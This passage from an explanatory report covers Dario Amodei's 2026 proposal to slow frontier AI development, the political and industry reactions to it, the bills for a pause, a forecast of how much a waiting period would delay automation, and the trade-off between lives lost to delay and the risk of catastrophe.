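Sam Altman of OpenAI and Musk both backed Amodei's proposal. Musk added that research itself was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding them would slow adoption and might prevent some misuse, but a company could still use its best AI to build the next one, and the gap in capability between the company and everyone else would grow.

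Governments were less receptive. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected a slowdown and that China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to curb Chinese AI. The newspaper had some grounds for suspicion because, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei also wants to restrict China's access to advanced chips so that it can't overtake the United States during a slowdown.

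In mid-September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported no consensus among American legislators. Some House Democrats wanted to delay a recess until Congress passed safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. Later that month, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord under which internal and external auditors would assess safety.

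In November the Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres were a major factor in their choice. But the new Congress doesn't meet until January 2027, when almost four of Amodei's 6 to 12 months will have passed. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) predicts that Democrats will struggle even then, because Trump dislikes anything that could hinder the industry.

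Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced bills that go much further than Amodei does. Landes says they would pause work on systems trained with more than 10^25 operations until a federal review process exists, and punish violations with up to 20 years in prison. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took about twice that many operations to train, so the pause would cover far more than the latest models.

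Amodei argues in a follow-up essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable. He instead proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly better model to improve its successors. Anthropic will try a 14-day version.

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) used a forecasting model to estimate how long this would delay automation. The longer waiting period would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. The 14-day version would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. The estimates are very uncertain, but they are far below the extra year or two Amodei had hoped for. Lifland wants an immediate pause in AI research and development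 and then a deal with China, because he thinks learning how to make superintelligence safe will take many years.

Somebody also has to check that companies obey any such limit. The online commentary *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* complains that companies haven't given evaluators all the access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

### The cost of delay

A slowdown could lead to many deaths. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. About 60 million people die each year, and if advanced AI would eventually prevent a fifth of those deaths, each year of delay would lead to about 12 million deaths. But a disaster that killed everyone would kill more than 8 billion people, so on this estimate a one-year delay would prevent more deaths than it caused if it reduced the chance of such a disaster by more than about 0.15 percentage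 points. The one-fifth figure is a guess, and the calculation leaves out future generations.

If companies delayed the next AI model by a year, cures might arrive less than a year late. Researchers could keep using existing AI in the meantime, and trials and laboratory equipment may hold medicine back more than a shortage of thinking does. People who expect AI to cure most diseases very quickly should expect a delay to do more harm.

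All of this assumes that a slowdown would make AI safer. If careful companies waited while careless ones caught up, patients would get cures later and the risk of disaster might even rise.
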